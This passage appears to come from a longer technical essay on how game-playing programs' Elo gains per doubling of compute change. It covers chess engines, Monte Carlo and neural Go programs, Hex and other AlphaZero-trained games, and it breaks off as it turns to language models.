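Leaving out draws makes the gain per doubling nearly constant for Gaviota, but Heinz's matches with Fritz 6 suggest that this does not hold for every engine. His scores and draw rates give win/loss gains of 251, 300, 258, 241, 244, 230 and 191 points for successive plies. Between the first match and the last, the Elo gain fell by almost half and the win/loss gain by about a quarter. The deeper copy lost roughly 125 games in the last match, which gives the 191-point figure a standard error of about 18 points. The 60-point fall in the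 win/loss gain is about three times the combined standard error of the two matches, so draws account for much of the decline in Fritz but not all of it.

Komodo 9.3 allows a better test because Strangmüller doubled its time directly and the Chessprogramming wiki lists the wins, draws and losses. The table also includes normalized Elo, a third measure explained below.

| Doubling | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Win/loss gain | Normalized Elo gain |
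|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 49.2% | 5.8% | 144 | 355 | 228 |
| 2 | 41.3% | 54.0% | 4.7% | 133 | 376 | 222 |
| 3 | 36.7% | 57.9% | 5.4% | 112 | 333 | 191 |
| 4 | 32.7% | 63.0% | 4.3% | 101 | 352 | 183 |
| 5 | 30.5% | 65.3% | 4.2% | 93 | 344 | 173 |
| 6 | 25.2% | 70.5% | 4.4% | 73 | 304 | 144 |
| 7 | 21.8% | 73.2% | 5.1% | 59 | 253 | 118 |
| 8 | 19.0% | 76.6% | 4.4% | 51 | 254 | 110 |

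Over the first five doublings of time, Komodo's win/loss gain per doubling shows no clear trend, while its Elo gain falls by a third. The win/loss gain then drops by about 100 points. Each win/loss figure has a standard error of roughly 14 to 17 points, so a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The first five doublings alone would have been good evidence for a constant win/loss gain, but the next three contradict it.

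Draws still explain most of the fall in Elo. Between the first doubling and the last, the faster copy's lead in points per game fell by 63%. If the faster copy had kept its original advantage in decisive games, the rise in draws would have reduced the lead by 54%.

Results for Houdini 3 are harder to interpret. Jouni Uski reported a test in the discussion that Laskos had started, with 1,000 games at each step from 1 to 15 plies. The Elo gain fell from 222 points to 46, and draws rose from 27% to 80%. The win/loss gain averaged about 335 points over the first five steps and 313 over the last five, but it swung widely in between, jumping to nearly 500 at the ninth ply, which nobody in the discussion could explain. These figures are compatible with a constant gain per ply but too erratic to establish one. Laskos had assumed that Houdini's ratio of wins to losses stayed constant, and then found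 that it seemed to fall in his own doubling data. One of his fits, posted in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, had the ratio approaching 1 at unlimited time, and another had it approaching 1.27. Under the first fit, the win/loss gain per doubling would shrink toward zero, while under the second it would level off at about 42 points.

Strangmüller later doubled the number of processor cores instead of the time. His 2020 results for Stockfish 11, in fastgm's *Elo gain by core doubling*, show the Elo gain falling from 91 points at the first doubling to 47 at the sixth, while the win/loss gain falls only from 255 to 218. Komodo 14's gains fell from 78 to 33 in Elo and from 288 to 191 in win/loss rating. Extra cores are an imperfect substitute for extra time, because cores working in parallel duplicate some of each other's search. One forum member noted that Stockfish 11, unlike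 Komodo 14, had a setting switched on by default that makes it avoid draws, which would widen its rating gaps.

If the faster copy wins only 19 games in a hundred, its failure to win the rest is also evidence of how much the extra time helps. A win/loss rating leaves out draws, so it discards this evidence and no longer predicts the match score. At the eighth doubling, Komodo's win/loss gap of 254 points would correspond to a score of 81% if there were no draws, but the actual score was 57%.

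Leaving out draws also makes the ratings depend on very few games. When Stockfish 14 with 16 seconds per move played a copy of itself with 8 seconds, the published percentages amount to 22 wins, 5 losses and 223 draws. The win/loss gain is 257 points, but with so few losses its standard error is about 86. A direct match between 2 and 16 seconds gives a gain of 520 points, while the three separate doublings add up to 645. The direct match had only three losses, too few to tell whether win/loss gaps add along a chain of engines.

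### Normalized Elo

The mathematician Michel Van den Bergh developed normalized Elo for a practical purpose. Stockfish's developers try out many small changes on a shared testing system called Fishtest, and they want to know how long a test will take before they start it. Normalized Elo divides the stronger side's advantage by the amount of chance variation in a single game:

normalized Elo = (800 / ln 10) × (S − ½) / σ

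Here σ is the standard deviation of one game's score. Its square is S(1 − S) − d/4, the same variance that Haworth used to reanalyse Heinz's matches. The constant makes the result agree with ordinary Elo for small gaps when there are no draws. More draws reduce the advantage but also reduce chance variation, so a small lead becomes easier to detect than its Elo value suggests. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* recommends this measure because the expected length of a test then depends only on the limits the testers set, whatever the draw rate or the openings.

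For Komodo 9.3, the gain in normalized Elo falls from 228 points at the first doubling to 110 at the eighth. The expected lead reaches two standard errors after about 9 games at the first doubling and about 40 at the eighth. These calculations treat every game as independent. Fishtest scores games in pairs with colours reversed, which changes the estimate of chance variation somewhat.

The 52% fall for normalized Elo lies between the 65% for Elo and the 28% for win/loss ratings because of how the three measures are related. For small gaps, Elo is approximately the win/loss rating multiplied by the share of decisive games, and normalized Elo is approximately the win/loss rating multiplied by the square root of that share. If the share keeps changing, the gain per doubling can be constant in at most one of the three measures, and with Komodo 9.3 it is constant in none of them.

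Normalized Elo also has no built-in rule for adding gaps, so the figure for player A against player C need not equal the sum of the figures for A against B and B against C. It measures how easy it is to tell from a match which of two players is stronger, so it is useful for planning tests but much less useful as a unit of capability.

### Openings near the edge of a win

Another remedy is to change the games instead of the formula. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Muller suggested starting engines from positions near the boundary between a win and a loss. A strong engine can make several small errors in a level position and still draw, but from these positions even a slightly better performance should change the result. He wanted to know whether gains measured this way would agree with win/loss ratings.

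To keep the match fair, each copy plays the favoured side once. The better copy might win with the advantage and then draw without it, taking 1.5 points out of 2. According to the Stockfish documentation, carefully built sets of unbalanced openings can greatly reduce the draw rate and increase Elo differences, so the choice of openings is an important factor in the measured Elo difference. By 2020 Laskos also thought such openings could solve the problem of too many draws.

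But unbalanced openings can make a pair of games uninformative in a new way. If White's advantage is too large, each copy wins with White and the pair ends 1–1, which doesn't show which copy is stronger even though neither game was drawn. A win/loss rating that counts games individually would record one win and one loss, pulling the ratio towards 1, so it is unsafe to use with unbalanced openings. The Chessprogramming wiki recommends treating the pair as the unit, with five possible scores from 0 to 2.

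Better openings could make the gains at long time limits larger and perhaps steadier. The gains still could not stay constant indefinitely, because two perfect players would split every pair of games evenly even from these openings. The measured gain per doubling would also depend on which openings the tester chose, since a set that produces more wins for the stronger engine raises the figure without any change to either engine.

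### Copies of one engine and outside opponents

Testing an engine against a copy of itself could exaggerate the value of extra time, because the two copies share the same knowledge and blind spots and differ only in how much they search. Against a different engine, many games may be decided by positions that one of them misjudges however deeply it searches.

A recent report of a constant gain illustrates the problem. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026) describes a small neural network that chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more effort on the moves that look most promising. Alsakka kept the network the same and doubled the number of simulations per move four times, from 800 to 12,800. Each simulation extends the search by one position. The network's rating rose by 46, 59, 64 and 64 points, which Alsakka summarised as a steady gain of about 55 per doubling with no sign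 of levelling off.

The ratings came from games against versions of Stockfish set to fixed strengths. Their margins of error ran from ±76 to ±115 points, larger than the gain at any single step. If the errors at the two ends are independent, the true total rise, measured at 233 points, could be anywhere from about 95 to 370, or 24 to 93 points per doubling. The ratings show that more search kept helping, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a constant gain per doubling from one that fell by half. Alsakka had already found this kind of rating unreliable. A modified search had appeared as strong as the original with a fraction of the computation, but thousands of direct games showed that it was about 200 points weaker with equal simulations.

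Direct matches between copies also gave a different gain. The version with 3,200 simulations beat the version with 800 by 260 points, or 130 per doubling, but the same two versions were 105 points apart when measured against Stockfish. Alsakka attributed the discrepancy to compression of ratings near the top of the scale. Muller had similarly warned that in the Komodo 5 experiment, where the only opponent was Houdini 3 at one fixed speed, an error in the assumed rating curve could look like a falling gain. Laskos answered that the rating models hardly differ over a range of 250 points. Alsakka's range was wider and the errors were larger, so chance, the rating curve and the two copies' shared weaknesses could all have contributed to the discrepancy.

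## Go programs given more playouts, processors or thinking time

Go offers a second test of the constant-gain rule, with almost no draws. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. The full board is 19×19, but experimenters often use 9×9 to save time. Black moves first, so White receives extra points, called komi. A komi of 7.5 points prevents equal scores, so every game has a winner. A program's Elo gain is then the same as its win/loss gain, and a rise in draws can't shrink it the way it did in chess.

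Fractional komi still leaves one source of compression, since two perfect players would split every pair of games, as they would with unbalanced chess openings. This might matter on 9×9, where strong programs could come close to perfect play. CGOS, a server on which Go programs play each other, changed its 9×9 komi from 7.5 to 7.0, which makes draws possible (Yamashita 2020, *CGOS max rating graph*). On the full board, the programs in the early experiments were far too weak for near-perfect play to be a concern.

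### More playouts

Most of these programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. The program works down the tree, favouring moves that have done well so far but sometimes trying less explored ones, until it reaches the end of a branch. It then runs a playout, a fast, partly random game from that position to the end, and adds the result to the record of every move along the path. After thousands of playouts, it plays the move it has tried most often. Each playout takes about the same amount of work, so doubling the number of playouts on one processor roughly doubles the thinking time.

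An early measurement seemed to support a constant gain per doubling. In *The Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Planning*, Gelly, Hoock and colleagues (2008) ran the Go program MoGo on one processor thread against a fixed release of itself on a 9×9 board. MoGo won 51.1% of games with 10 seconds of computing, 62.0% with 20 seconds and 74.4% with 40. The two doublings added 77 and 100 Elo points, which are equal within the margins of error. They concluded that MoGo wins 63% of games against a version with half the time, a gain of about 92 points.

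Don Dailey's study of 9×9 Go covered a much longer range and included several kinds of opponents. In the forum discussion *Computer are strong?!*, topazg quoted ratings from the study that put MoGo at 2063 with about 8,000 playouts per move and 2959 with about 4 million. MoGo gained almost exactly 100 points per doubling on average, but the gains fell from 135 points for each of the first three doublings to 96 for each of the next three and 67 for each of the last three.

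*Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues, 2010) reports games between copies of MoGo, one with twice as many playouts as the other.

| Playouts per move | Score, 9×9 | Elo gain, 9×9 | Score, 19×19 | Elo gain, 19×19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 v 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 8,000 v 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 v 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
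| 512,000 v 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, the first doubling in the table multiplied MoGo's Bradley–Terry strength by 9.5 and the last by only 1.4, an 85% fall in the gain per doubling. Draws played no part in this, so the declines that remained in chess after experimenters left out draws are not peculiar to chess or to the way they corrected for draws.

The playouts themselves are part of the problem. In a capturing race, two groups of stones can each survive only by capturing the other. Bourki's team gave MoGo a position in which Black had already won such a race and should play elsewhere, as a beginner would see. MoGo played elsewhere every time with 1,000 playouts per move, but only 58% of the time with 30,000. Averaging more playouts reduces random error, but if most playouts get the result of a race wrong in the same way, the average will be wrong too. The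 search can correct this only by growing the tree deep enough to work out the race move by move.

In 2010, Richard Segal reported the same decline in Fuego, another Monte Carlo program. He ran it on a single core and played 1,000 full-board games at each step between two copies, one with twice the total time of the other. Each doubling gained less than the one before. An exponential curve fitted to the gains pointed to a ceiling far below perfect play, and Segal guessed that Fuego on its tournament hardware was already within 500 points of that ceiling. In theory, Monte Carlo tree search finds the best move if it runs long enough, but it can need such an enormous number of playouts that, as Segal acknowledged, a fitted curve may not distinguish a true ceiling from extremely slow improvement.

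Those matches were all self-play. *PACHI* (Baudiš and Gailly, 2012) instead reports games between the program Pachi and Fuego, which always had 550,000 playouts per move. Pachi's playouts ranged from 15,625 to 8 million per move, with 5,000 games at each setting. Near the middle of that range, where the two programs used equal time, a doubling gained about 100 Elo points. At the top it gained about 50, and Pachi's strength had not levelled off. Testing more playouts was impractical because each game already took more than nine hours.

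Pachi gave Fuego either 22.5 or 50.5 points at the start to keep the match from becoming one-sided. The curves for the two handicaps had nearly the same shape, but one was lower. This is evidence that the decline was not caused by Pachi winning nearly every game at high settings.

### More processors

As in chess, extra processors may help less than extra time. In Go, this is because the results of one playout cannot guide others running at the same moment. In MoGo's 9×9 tests, two threads did as well as one thread with twice the time, but four threads did only about as well as one thread with three times the time.

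Later programs lost less from running in parallel. Pachi with 22 cores on one machine played as well as a single core given 21.7 ± 0.5 times as long. Rémi Coulom found that his program Crazy Stone scaled almost linearly up to 24 cores on the full board. Within one well-designed machine, then, doubling the cores could be nearly interchangeable with doubling the time.

Separate machines do not share memory, and the gain from adding them depends heavily on how often they exchange results. When Gelly and colleagues let 43 machines search independently and pooled their statistics only at the end of each move, the cluster beat a single machine in 59% of games. That is 63 Elo points for 5.4 doublings of hardware, or 12 per doubling. Nine machines that averaged their statistics several times a second won 79% of games on the small board, or about 73 points per doubling.

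Bourki and colleagues later ran 32 machines in this way. Together, the machines beat a single machine in 95.1% of games on the full board, a gain of 103 points per doubling, but in only 75.9% on 9×9, a gain of 40 per doubling. On the small board, adding machines beyond 8 or 16 made almost no difference.

The measured gain also depends on the opponent. Baudiš and Gailly found that a 128-machine version of Pachi was 340 points stronger than a two-machine version in self-play, but only 200 points stronger when both played Fuego. Going from one core to two gained 380 points in self-play and 150 against Fuego. They called the usual practice of reporting only self-play results "rather misleading". Coulom said in *Go questions*, a discussion with Daniel Shawul, that in his experience an improvement worth N points against another Monte Carlo program was usually worth about N/2 against GNU Go, which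 used older methods, and perhaps less against people.

### AlphaGo and other neural programs

DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to the tree search. A policy network suggests promising moves and a value network estimates who is winning, so the program can choose a good move after examining far fewer positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives ratings for versions with different hardware, all taking two seconds per move. The single-machine versions below had 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics processors (GPUs) to run the networks, and differed only in the number of search threads. The distributed versions used many machines, and the last column gives their gain per doubling of GPUs.

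| Version | Search threads | GPUs | Elo rating | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 1 | 8 | 2203 | – |
| Single machine | 2 | 8 | 2393 | 190 |
| Single machine | 4 | 8 | 2564 | 171 |
| Single machine | 8 | 8 | 2665 | 101 |
| Single machine | 16 | 8 | 2778 | 113 |
| Single machine | 32 | 8 | 2867 | 89 |
| Distributed | 12 | 64 | 2937 | – |
| Distributed | 24 | 112 | 3079 | 176 |
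| Distributed | 40 | 176 | 3140 | 94 |
| Distributed | 64 | 280 | 3168 | 42 |

The gain shrinks in both series. The size of the last gain in the distributed series is very uncertain, because the version with 280 GPUs scored 53% against the version with 176 (95% interval 39% to 67%). The gains from the early steps are more certain.

When AlphaGo ran 40 threads and only the number of GPUs changed, going from one GPU to two gained 557 points, from two to four 112, and from four to eight 40. The first gain was probably so large because 40 threads had been queuing for a single GPU. Moving from the best single machine to the smallest distributed version multiplied the number of GPUs by eight and gained only 47 points, or 16 per doubling, though the distributed version also ran fewer threads. Even within AlphaGo, the gain from doubling the hardware varies because it depends on which part was limiting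 the search.

The single-machine results also test whether the rating gains from each doubling add up. The five doublings from 1 to 32 threads total 664 points, which predicts a score of 98% in direct play, and 32 threads did win 98% of games against one thread. But 16 threads won only 86% of games against one thread (interval 72% to 94%), compared with the 96% their ratings predict. The matches were too short to show whether this shortfall was due to chance.

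Removing search shows how much it contributes. With five seconds per move, the full AlphaGo was rated 2890, while its policy network alone was rated 1517. For AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that learned without human games, DeepMind reported 5185 with search and 3055 for the network alone. Search therefore added 1,373 and 2,130 points, but two end points are consistent with steady gains, shrinking gains or a single large jump when search begins.

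In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Kai Laskos matched two copies of Crazy Stone, a smaller neural program, giving one 10 seconds per move and the other 5. They played first on a phone and then on a computer 10 to 12 times as fast. The copy with 10 seconds won 58 of 80 games on the phone and 56 of 80 on the computer, for gains of 168 and 147 Elo points. The gain from doubling the thinking time therefore changed little over about three and a half doublings of hardware speed. But each figure has a standard error of more than 40 points, so the matches could easily have failed to detect a fall of a third.

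In *Strength as error distribution*, a 2020 forum discussion with moha, Friday9i reported an informal test of KataGo, a strong open-source program. The test measured the advantage of extra visits (KataGo's equivalent of playouts) in points on the board instead of Elo. The gain from x visits to 2x plus the gain from 2x to 4x almost exactly equalled the gain from x to 4x. In the example, which Friday9i quoted from memory, the two doublings gained 13 and 11 points, against a measured 23 points from x to 4x, so the second doubling may have been worth slightly less than the first. KataGo's developer also reported a gain of very roughly 300 Elo points per doubling, but for computation spent on training the network.

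### Very few playouts

Althoefer found the small gains at the lower end of the range using the simplest Monte Carlo method, which builds no tree. The program plays k random games after each legal move and chooses the move with the best results. In ConHex, a board game in which players connect opposite sides, each match consisted of 2,000 games between a program playing k random games per move and one playing 2k.

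| Random games per move | Score of the copy with more | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 v 1 | 63% | 92 |
| 8 v 4 | 73% | 173 |
| 32 v 16 | 79% | 230 |
| 128 v 64 | 73% | 173 |
| 512 v 256 | 58% | 56 |
| 1,024 v 512 | 55% | 35 |

Althoefer called this shape a basin, because a plot of the weaker side's score dips in the middle. With one or two random games per move, both copies play almost at random, while with hundreds, both choose moves nearly as well as this method allows. Even unlimited random games can rate a wrong move highest, so that limit falls short of perfect play.

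A wide basin would look like a constant gain to anyone who measured only its middle. If five successive doublings gave the stronger copy 59%, 60%, 61%, 60% and 59%, matches of 100 games would be far too short to show the dip in the weaker copy's score. Althoefer needed up to 11 million games per match to trace the flattest basins. One simple racing game had two separate basins.

It is unclear whether full Go programs also have a low range in which gains rise. Althoefer noted a hint of one in 13×13 Go, where the fastest version of the program Leela Lite seemed too strong for the pattern. On the full board, MoGo's gains were already falling between 1,000 and 4,000 playouts, so any range in which they rise must lie below that.

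### Handicap stones

Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, which are extra stones the weaker player has on the board at the start. A difference of one amateur rank (one dan, for strong players) corresponds to roughly one stone. A stone is close to a free move, so it has a meaning in the game that an Elo point lacks.

For players on the Go server KGS, Silver and colleagues equated one amateur dan with about 230 Elo points, or a 79% chance of winning. But the value varies with strength. In their own tournament, for example, they gave three other programs four handicap stones, which amounted to three free moves under the tournament's rules. The rating of Pachi, the weakest of the three, rose by 458 points, or 153 per free move. Zen's rose by 525, or 175 per move, and Crazy Stone's by 597, or 199 per move.

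European ratings show the same trend among people. By Laskos's conversion, the phone's gain of 168 Elo points was worth 0.87 of a rank at 3 dan, and the computer's gain of 147 points was worth 0.63 of a rank at 6 dan. A rank is therefore about 193 points wide at 3 dan and 233 at 6 dan. Another contributor to the discussion with moha, gennan, compared KataGo's estimates of Black's chances before and after Black gave up the first move. They fell from 44% to 6.2%, a difference of 430 Elo points.

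These widths can be used to compare two imaginary programs, one that gains 150 Elo points per doubling at every level and one that gains half a stone.

| Level | Elo points per stone | Stones gained by the first program | Elo points gained by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dan | 193 | 0.78 | 97 |
| 6 dan | 233 | 0.64 | 117 |
| KataGo | 430 | 0.35 | 215 |

With each doubling of compute, the first program gains a constant amount of Elo but a shrinking number of stones, while the second gains a constant number of stones but a growing amount of Elo. Go players commonly use both units, and a program can't have constant gains in both.

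A likely reason is that stronger players are more consistent. A free move is worth about 12 points on the board, judging by Pachi's games against Fuego. Those 12 points would seldom change the winner between two beginners whose final margin swings by 50 points from game to game, but they would nearly always do so between two experts whose margin swings by only a few. moha made a similar argument, that the total varies less when the errors are smaller.

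The handicap stone also has weaknesses as a unit. Baudiš and Gailly found that a stone was worth only about 70 Elo points to Pachi against Fuego, less than half of what the AlphaGo tournament implies for the same program, and they expected a larger value in self-play. Programs also need to learn handicap play separately. KataGo's developer said that special training had gained it about 250 Elo points in handicap games while barely changing its strength in even games. Two programs that are equally strong in even games can therefore differ greatly in handicap games.

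The two units also treat perfect play differently. In gennan's rough conversion, a perfect player is about three and a half stones above KataGo but infinitely far above it in Elo, an assumption built into the formula. The conversion puts the AlphaGo version that beat the champion Lee Sedol at 3750 Elo and AlphaGo Zero at 5180. A program gaining 100 Elo per doubling would need about 14 doublings to cover that gap, and would end up less than two stones stronger.

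## Hex players trained up to perfect play

Nobody knows exactly how far the best chess programs are from perfect play, so when their gain per doubling of compute shrinks, it is hard to tell whether they are nearing perfect play or using the extra time badly. The board game Hex removes much of this doubt because computers have worked out perfect play on boards up to 9×9. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagonal cells, which can be any size, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. One of them always succeeds, so there are no draws.

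### Seven boards and one slope

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 Hex players, with networks of different sizes, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The players followed the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero. Jones saved about 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and each pair of snapshots for the same board played 1,024 games. A match of that length between equal players has a standard error of about 11 Elo points, compared with 78 for the 20-game matches between versions of Belle.

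An Elo scale usually has no natural zero, but here perfect play serves as zero. Each player's rating is its distance below perfect play, so all seven boards can go on one chart even though players for different boards never play each other.

For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating that any snapshot reached. On every board, players with very little training do no better than random. With more training, the rating climbs in a nearly straight line against log compute until it levels off at perfect play. Larger boards take more compute to reach the same distance from perfect play, but one slope fits the climb on all of them, at about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. That is about 150 points per doubling, with strength growing as compute to the power 1.25.

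This is stronger support for a constant gain than anything from chess or Go, but Jones varied training compute, whereas the chess and Go experiments mostly gave one program more time per move. Neighbouring points on Jones's curve can come from networks of different sizes, so the 150 points are the gain from doubling training compute and choosing the best network for it. Larger networks also do more calculation per move, so test-time compute tends to rise along the curve too.

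Elo ratings in Hex have a ceiling even though the game has no draws. A perfect player who moves first always wins, so players often use a "pie rule" that lets the second player swap sides after the first stone. Jones left this rule out and had each player move first in half of the games. Suppose a fairly good player makes a losing mistake in a fraction q of the games where it moves first against a perfect opponent. The perfect player wins those games and every game where it moves first, so it scores (1 + q)/2. The gap between them is 191 Elo points if q is 50%, 35 points if q is 10%, and only 3.5 points if q is 1%, so near perfect play, making ten times fewer mistakes hardly raises the rating.

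*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) suggests that in a game without draws, a player's Bradley–Terry strength against a fixed opponent could grow without limit. In Hex, it can't if the opponent sometimes plays flawlessly when moving first.

### The highest random number wins

Jones also restated the slope as a rule of thumb that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of their games. The fitted slope of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute implies slightly more, since doubling compute multiplies strength by 2^1.25, or 2.38, which gives a win share of 70.4%. A share of exactly two thirds would need a slope of 400. A check against the top agent gave a slope of 600, which implies 74%.

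Two thirds is the prediction of a toy model that Jones credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If A draws n numbers and B draws m from the same continuous distribution, each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest. A's chance of winning is therefore

n / (n + m)

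This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strength equal to compute. If A has twice as many draws as B, A wins exactly two thirds of the time. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for the best of several independent attempts at a task. If one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, the Elo gap is 400 × log10(n/m), or about 120 points per doubling, whatever the distribution of the attempts' scores.

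The model shows how a constant gain per doubling could arise without any special feature of the game. It would also explain why the slope is the same on every board, since a harder board might change the distribution of the numbers but not the chance that A holds the highest. Jones wondered whether Hex players in effect have a pool of strategies that grows in proportion to their compute, and the better strategy wins. But with evidence from only one game, Jones thought the model's agreement with the Hex results could only count as serendipity.

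There are good reasons for that caution. Fogelson and colleagues relay a similar picture from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each player holds lottery tickets in proportion to its strength and a single draw picks the winner. That picture fits any players who obey the Bradley–Terry formula, however they became strong. The random-number model also makes the number of tickets proportional to compute, so the exponent is 1. The Hex exponent of 1.25 gives fairly similar odds over one doubling, but the difference grows with each further doubling. With 100 times the compute, the model gives odds of 100 to 1, while the Hex slope gives 316 to 1.

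The model also has no ceiling, because a higher number is always possible. Adding a best possible number, which stands for perfect play, gives it one. Suppose every draw has the same small chance of being that number, and two players who both have it split their games evenly. While players rarely draw the best number, each doubling still gains 120 points. Starting from the point where the player with less compute has a 29% chance of drawing it at least once, successive doublings gain 117, 104, 68, 20 and 1 points. Jones found the same shape, a straight climb that ends in a fairly sudden plateau, though many other models could produce it.

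Even without a ceiling, gains can also vanish if the draws are not independent. Liu and colleagues consider a searcher that settles early on one approach, chosen at random, and draws all its later attempts from that approach's bell curve. The best of T attempts lies roughly √(2 ln T) standard deviations above the approach's average. Going from one million attempts to two million raises the best by only about 0.13 standard deviations, and each further doubling adds less. Eventually the luck of the first choice decides the result, and a searcher with twice as many attempts as its opponent wins only half the time. MoGo had a related problem with capturing races.

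### Connect Four, Pentago and Oware

Three other games gave exponents well below the value near 1 that we would expect if the random-number model described games in general. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid to make a line of four, and on Pentago, in which they make a line of five and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 players in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. In both games, strength grew as training compute to the power 0.55, less than half the exponent for Hex. In Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, the exponent was 0.37, though this figure is less reliable because the largest networks trained badly.

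| Source of the slope | Elo gain per tenfold compute | Elo gain per doubling | Exponent | Win share with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number model | 400 | 120 | 1 | 66.7% |
| Hex, main fit | 500 | 151 | 1.25 | 70.4% |
| Hex, check against the top agent | 600 | 181 | 1.5 | 73.9% |
| Connect Four | 220 | 66 | 0.55 | 59.4% |
| Pentago | 220 | 66 | 0.55 | 59.4% |
| Oware | 148 | 45 | 0.37 | 56.4% |

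The straight-line relationship therefore carries over from Hex to the other games much better than its slope does. Neumann and Gros could not explain why the exponents differ so much. They suggested that the difference might come from the games themselves or from the network design, because Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider while they changed only the width. If network design is the reason, the capability gained per doubling depends on how a developer builds the player, even within one game.

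They also confirmed that the plateaus came from perfect play. In Connect Four, they matched the players against a perfect solver, and the line broke only where the networks came within ten Elo points of the solver. No complete solver was practical for Pentago, so they made a benchmark by giving their best player ten times the search and restricting its early moves to optimal ones from a four-terabyte database. The line again ended where the players approached the benchmark.

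In Go, self-play had exaggerated some gains by a factor of two, so the choice of opponents matters. Neumann and Gros built a second set of Connect Four opponents by varying how often the solver chose worse moves, from perfect play down to random play. They then recalculated their own players' ratings, excluding games between those players. Strength still grew as a power of network size, with almost the same exponent, so the power law in Connect Four did not result from matching similar players against each other.

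For players trained until they stopped improving, that size exponent was 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, or about 105 Elo points for each doubling of the network. But every player searched 300 steps per move, so larger networks used more compute per move. When Neumann and Gros gave all Connect Four players the same compute per move, the exponent was much smaller, and the largest networks fell below the line. Some of the apparent gain from size therefore comes from test-time compute.

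Researchers have since extended this rating method to tasks with no opponent. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) rates agents trained on single-player tasks by pairing them in simulated games, and fits a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of training compute. It gives random play a rating of zero. This reference point is enough to compare gains, but unlike perfect play in Hex, it doesn't show how much further the line can continue.

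### Where the power law may come from

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) looks for an explanation in how often positions occur. If players choose at random among b moves each turn and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position, there are b^t possible positions after t turns, each occurring in one game out of b^t. The nth most common position therefore occurs in roughly one game out of n. This pattern is called Zipf's law, a name first used for a similar pattern in word frequencies. In games between trained Connect Four and Pentago players, the frequency fell as 1/n^a, with a between about 0.8 and 1.

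One theory of language models connects such a pattern to power laws. It assumes that a network learns separate skills, starting with the ones used most often, and that each skill takes up a fixed amount of capacity. A network twice as large then learns twice as many skills, but the new ones come up less often. If the frequencies follow a steep enough power law, the remaining error falls as a power of network size.

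Some of the evidence fits, since the networks judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common ones come early in the game and take a conventional solver far longer to evaluate. Neumann and Gros also varied how much randomness the trained players used to choose moves. Within a range that did not worsen their moves, this changed both the frequency pattern and the exponent relating strength to size. So the gain from doubling a network's size depends partly on a setting that the tester chooses after training.

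The theory does not yet predict the measured exponents. Its formula gives an exponent of *a* − 1 for the fall in error, which is zero or negative for most values of *a* measured during training. The theory also concerns prediction error, and nobody has worked out how that error translates into playing strength. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that a full theory is still missing.

They also found games in which the power law breaks well before perfect play. In Oware and checkers, players got stronger as their networks grew, up to a certain size, beyond which doubling the network made them weaker. A ceiling on playing strength can't explain this, because Oware players trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Both games remove pieces from the board, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions. When Oware positions are ranked by how often they occur, these late positions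 make up more than 80% of those ranked below about 160th. The larger networks judged late positions better but openings worse, which weakened their play overall because a short search can usually handle the endings anyway. The researchers suspect that the large networks learned the openings early in training and then partly forgot them.

### More search for a finished player

Jones also varied test-time compute by taking Hex snapshots, training them no further, and changing only how many positions they searched per move. Each snapshot's rating followed an S-shaped curve against log test-time compute, with small gains at first, then large ones, then small ones again. Althoefer's random-game players showed the same pattern. Jones used these curves to estimate how much search can replace a given amount of training.

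*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) fitted one of the curves, for a snapshot that had searched 64 positions per move during training, with a formula that joins several power laws at smooth bends. The formula was fitted to the smaller searches and accurately predicted the ratings at larger ones. It also worked for Connect Four training curves. But Caballero and colleagues note that with enough bends the formula can fit any smooth curve, so its success does not show that the gain per doubling is constant. For a fixed Hex player, the gain is close to constant only in the steep middle of the curve.

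## Language models given more computation at answer time

Researchers usually score language models by the percentage of a fixed set of questions they answer correctly, not by matches against opponents. Varying their test-time compute is simple, because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) cites a common estimate of two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (adjustable number). Doubling the length of the reasoning a model writes before it answers therefore roughly doubles the computation. For very long chains of reasoning, the factor is somewhat above two, because the model also compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

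A model working as an agent can run for much longer. It runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes over hundreds of turns. Evaluators usually cap the total number of tokens the agent reads and writes. Rereading old text takes less computation than writing new text, because the computer can store its earlier work, so doubling an agent's token budget doubles its compute only approximately.

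### OpenAI's 2024 chart

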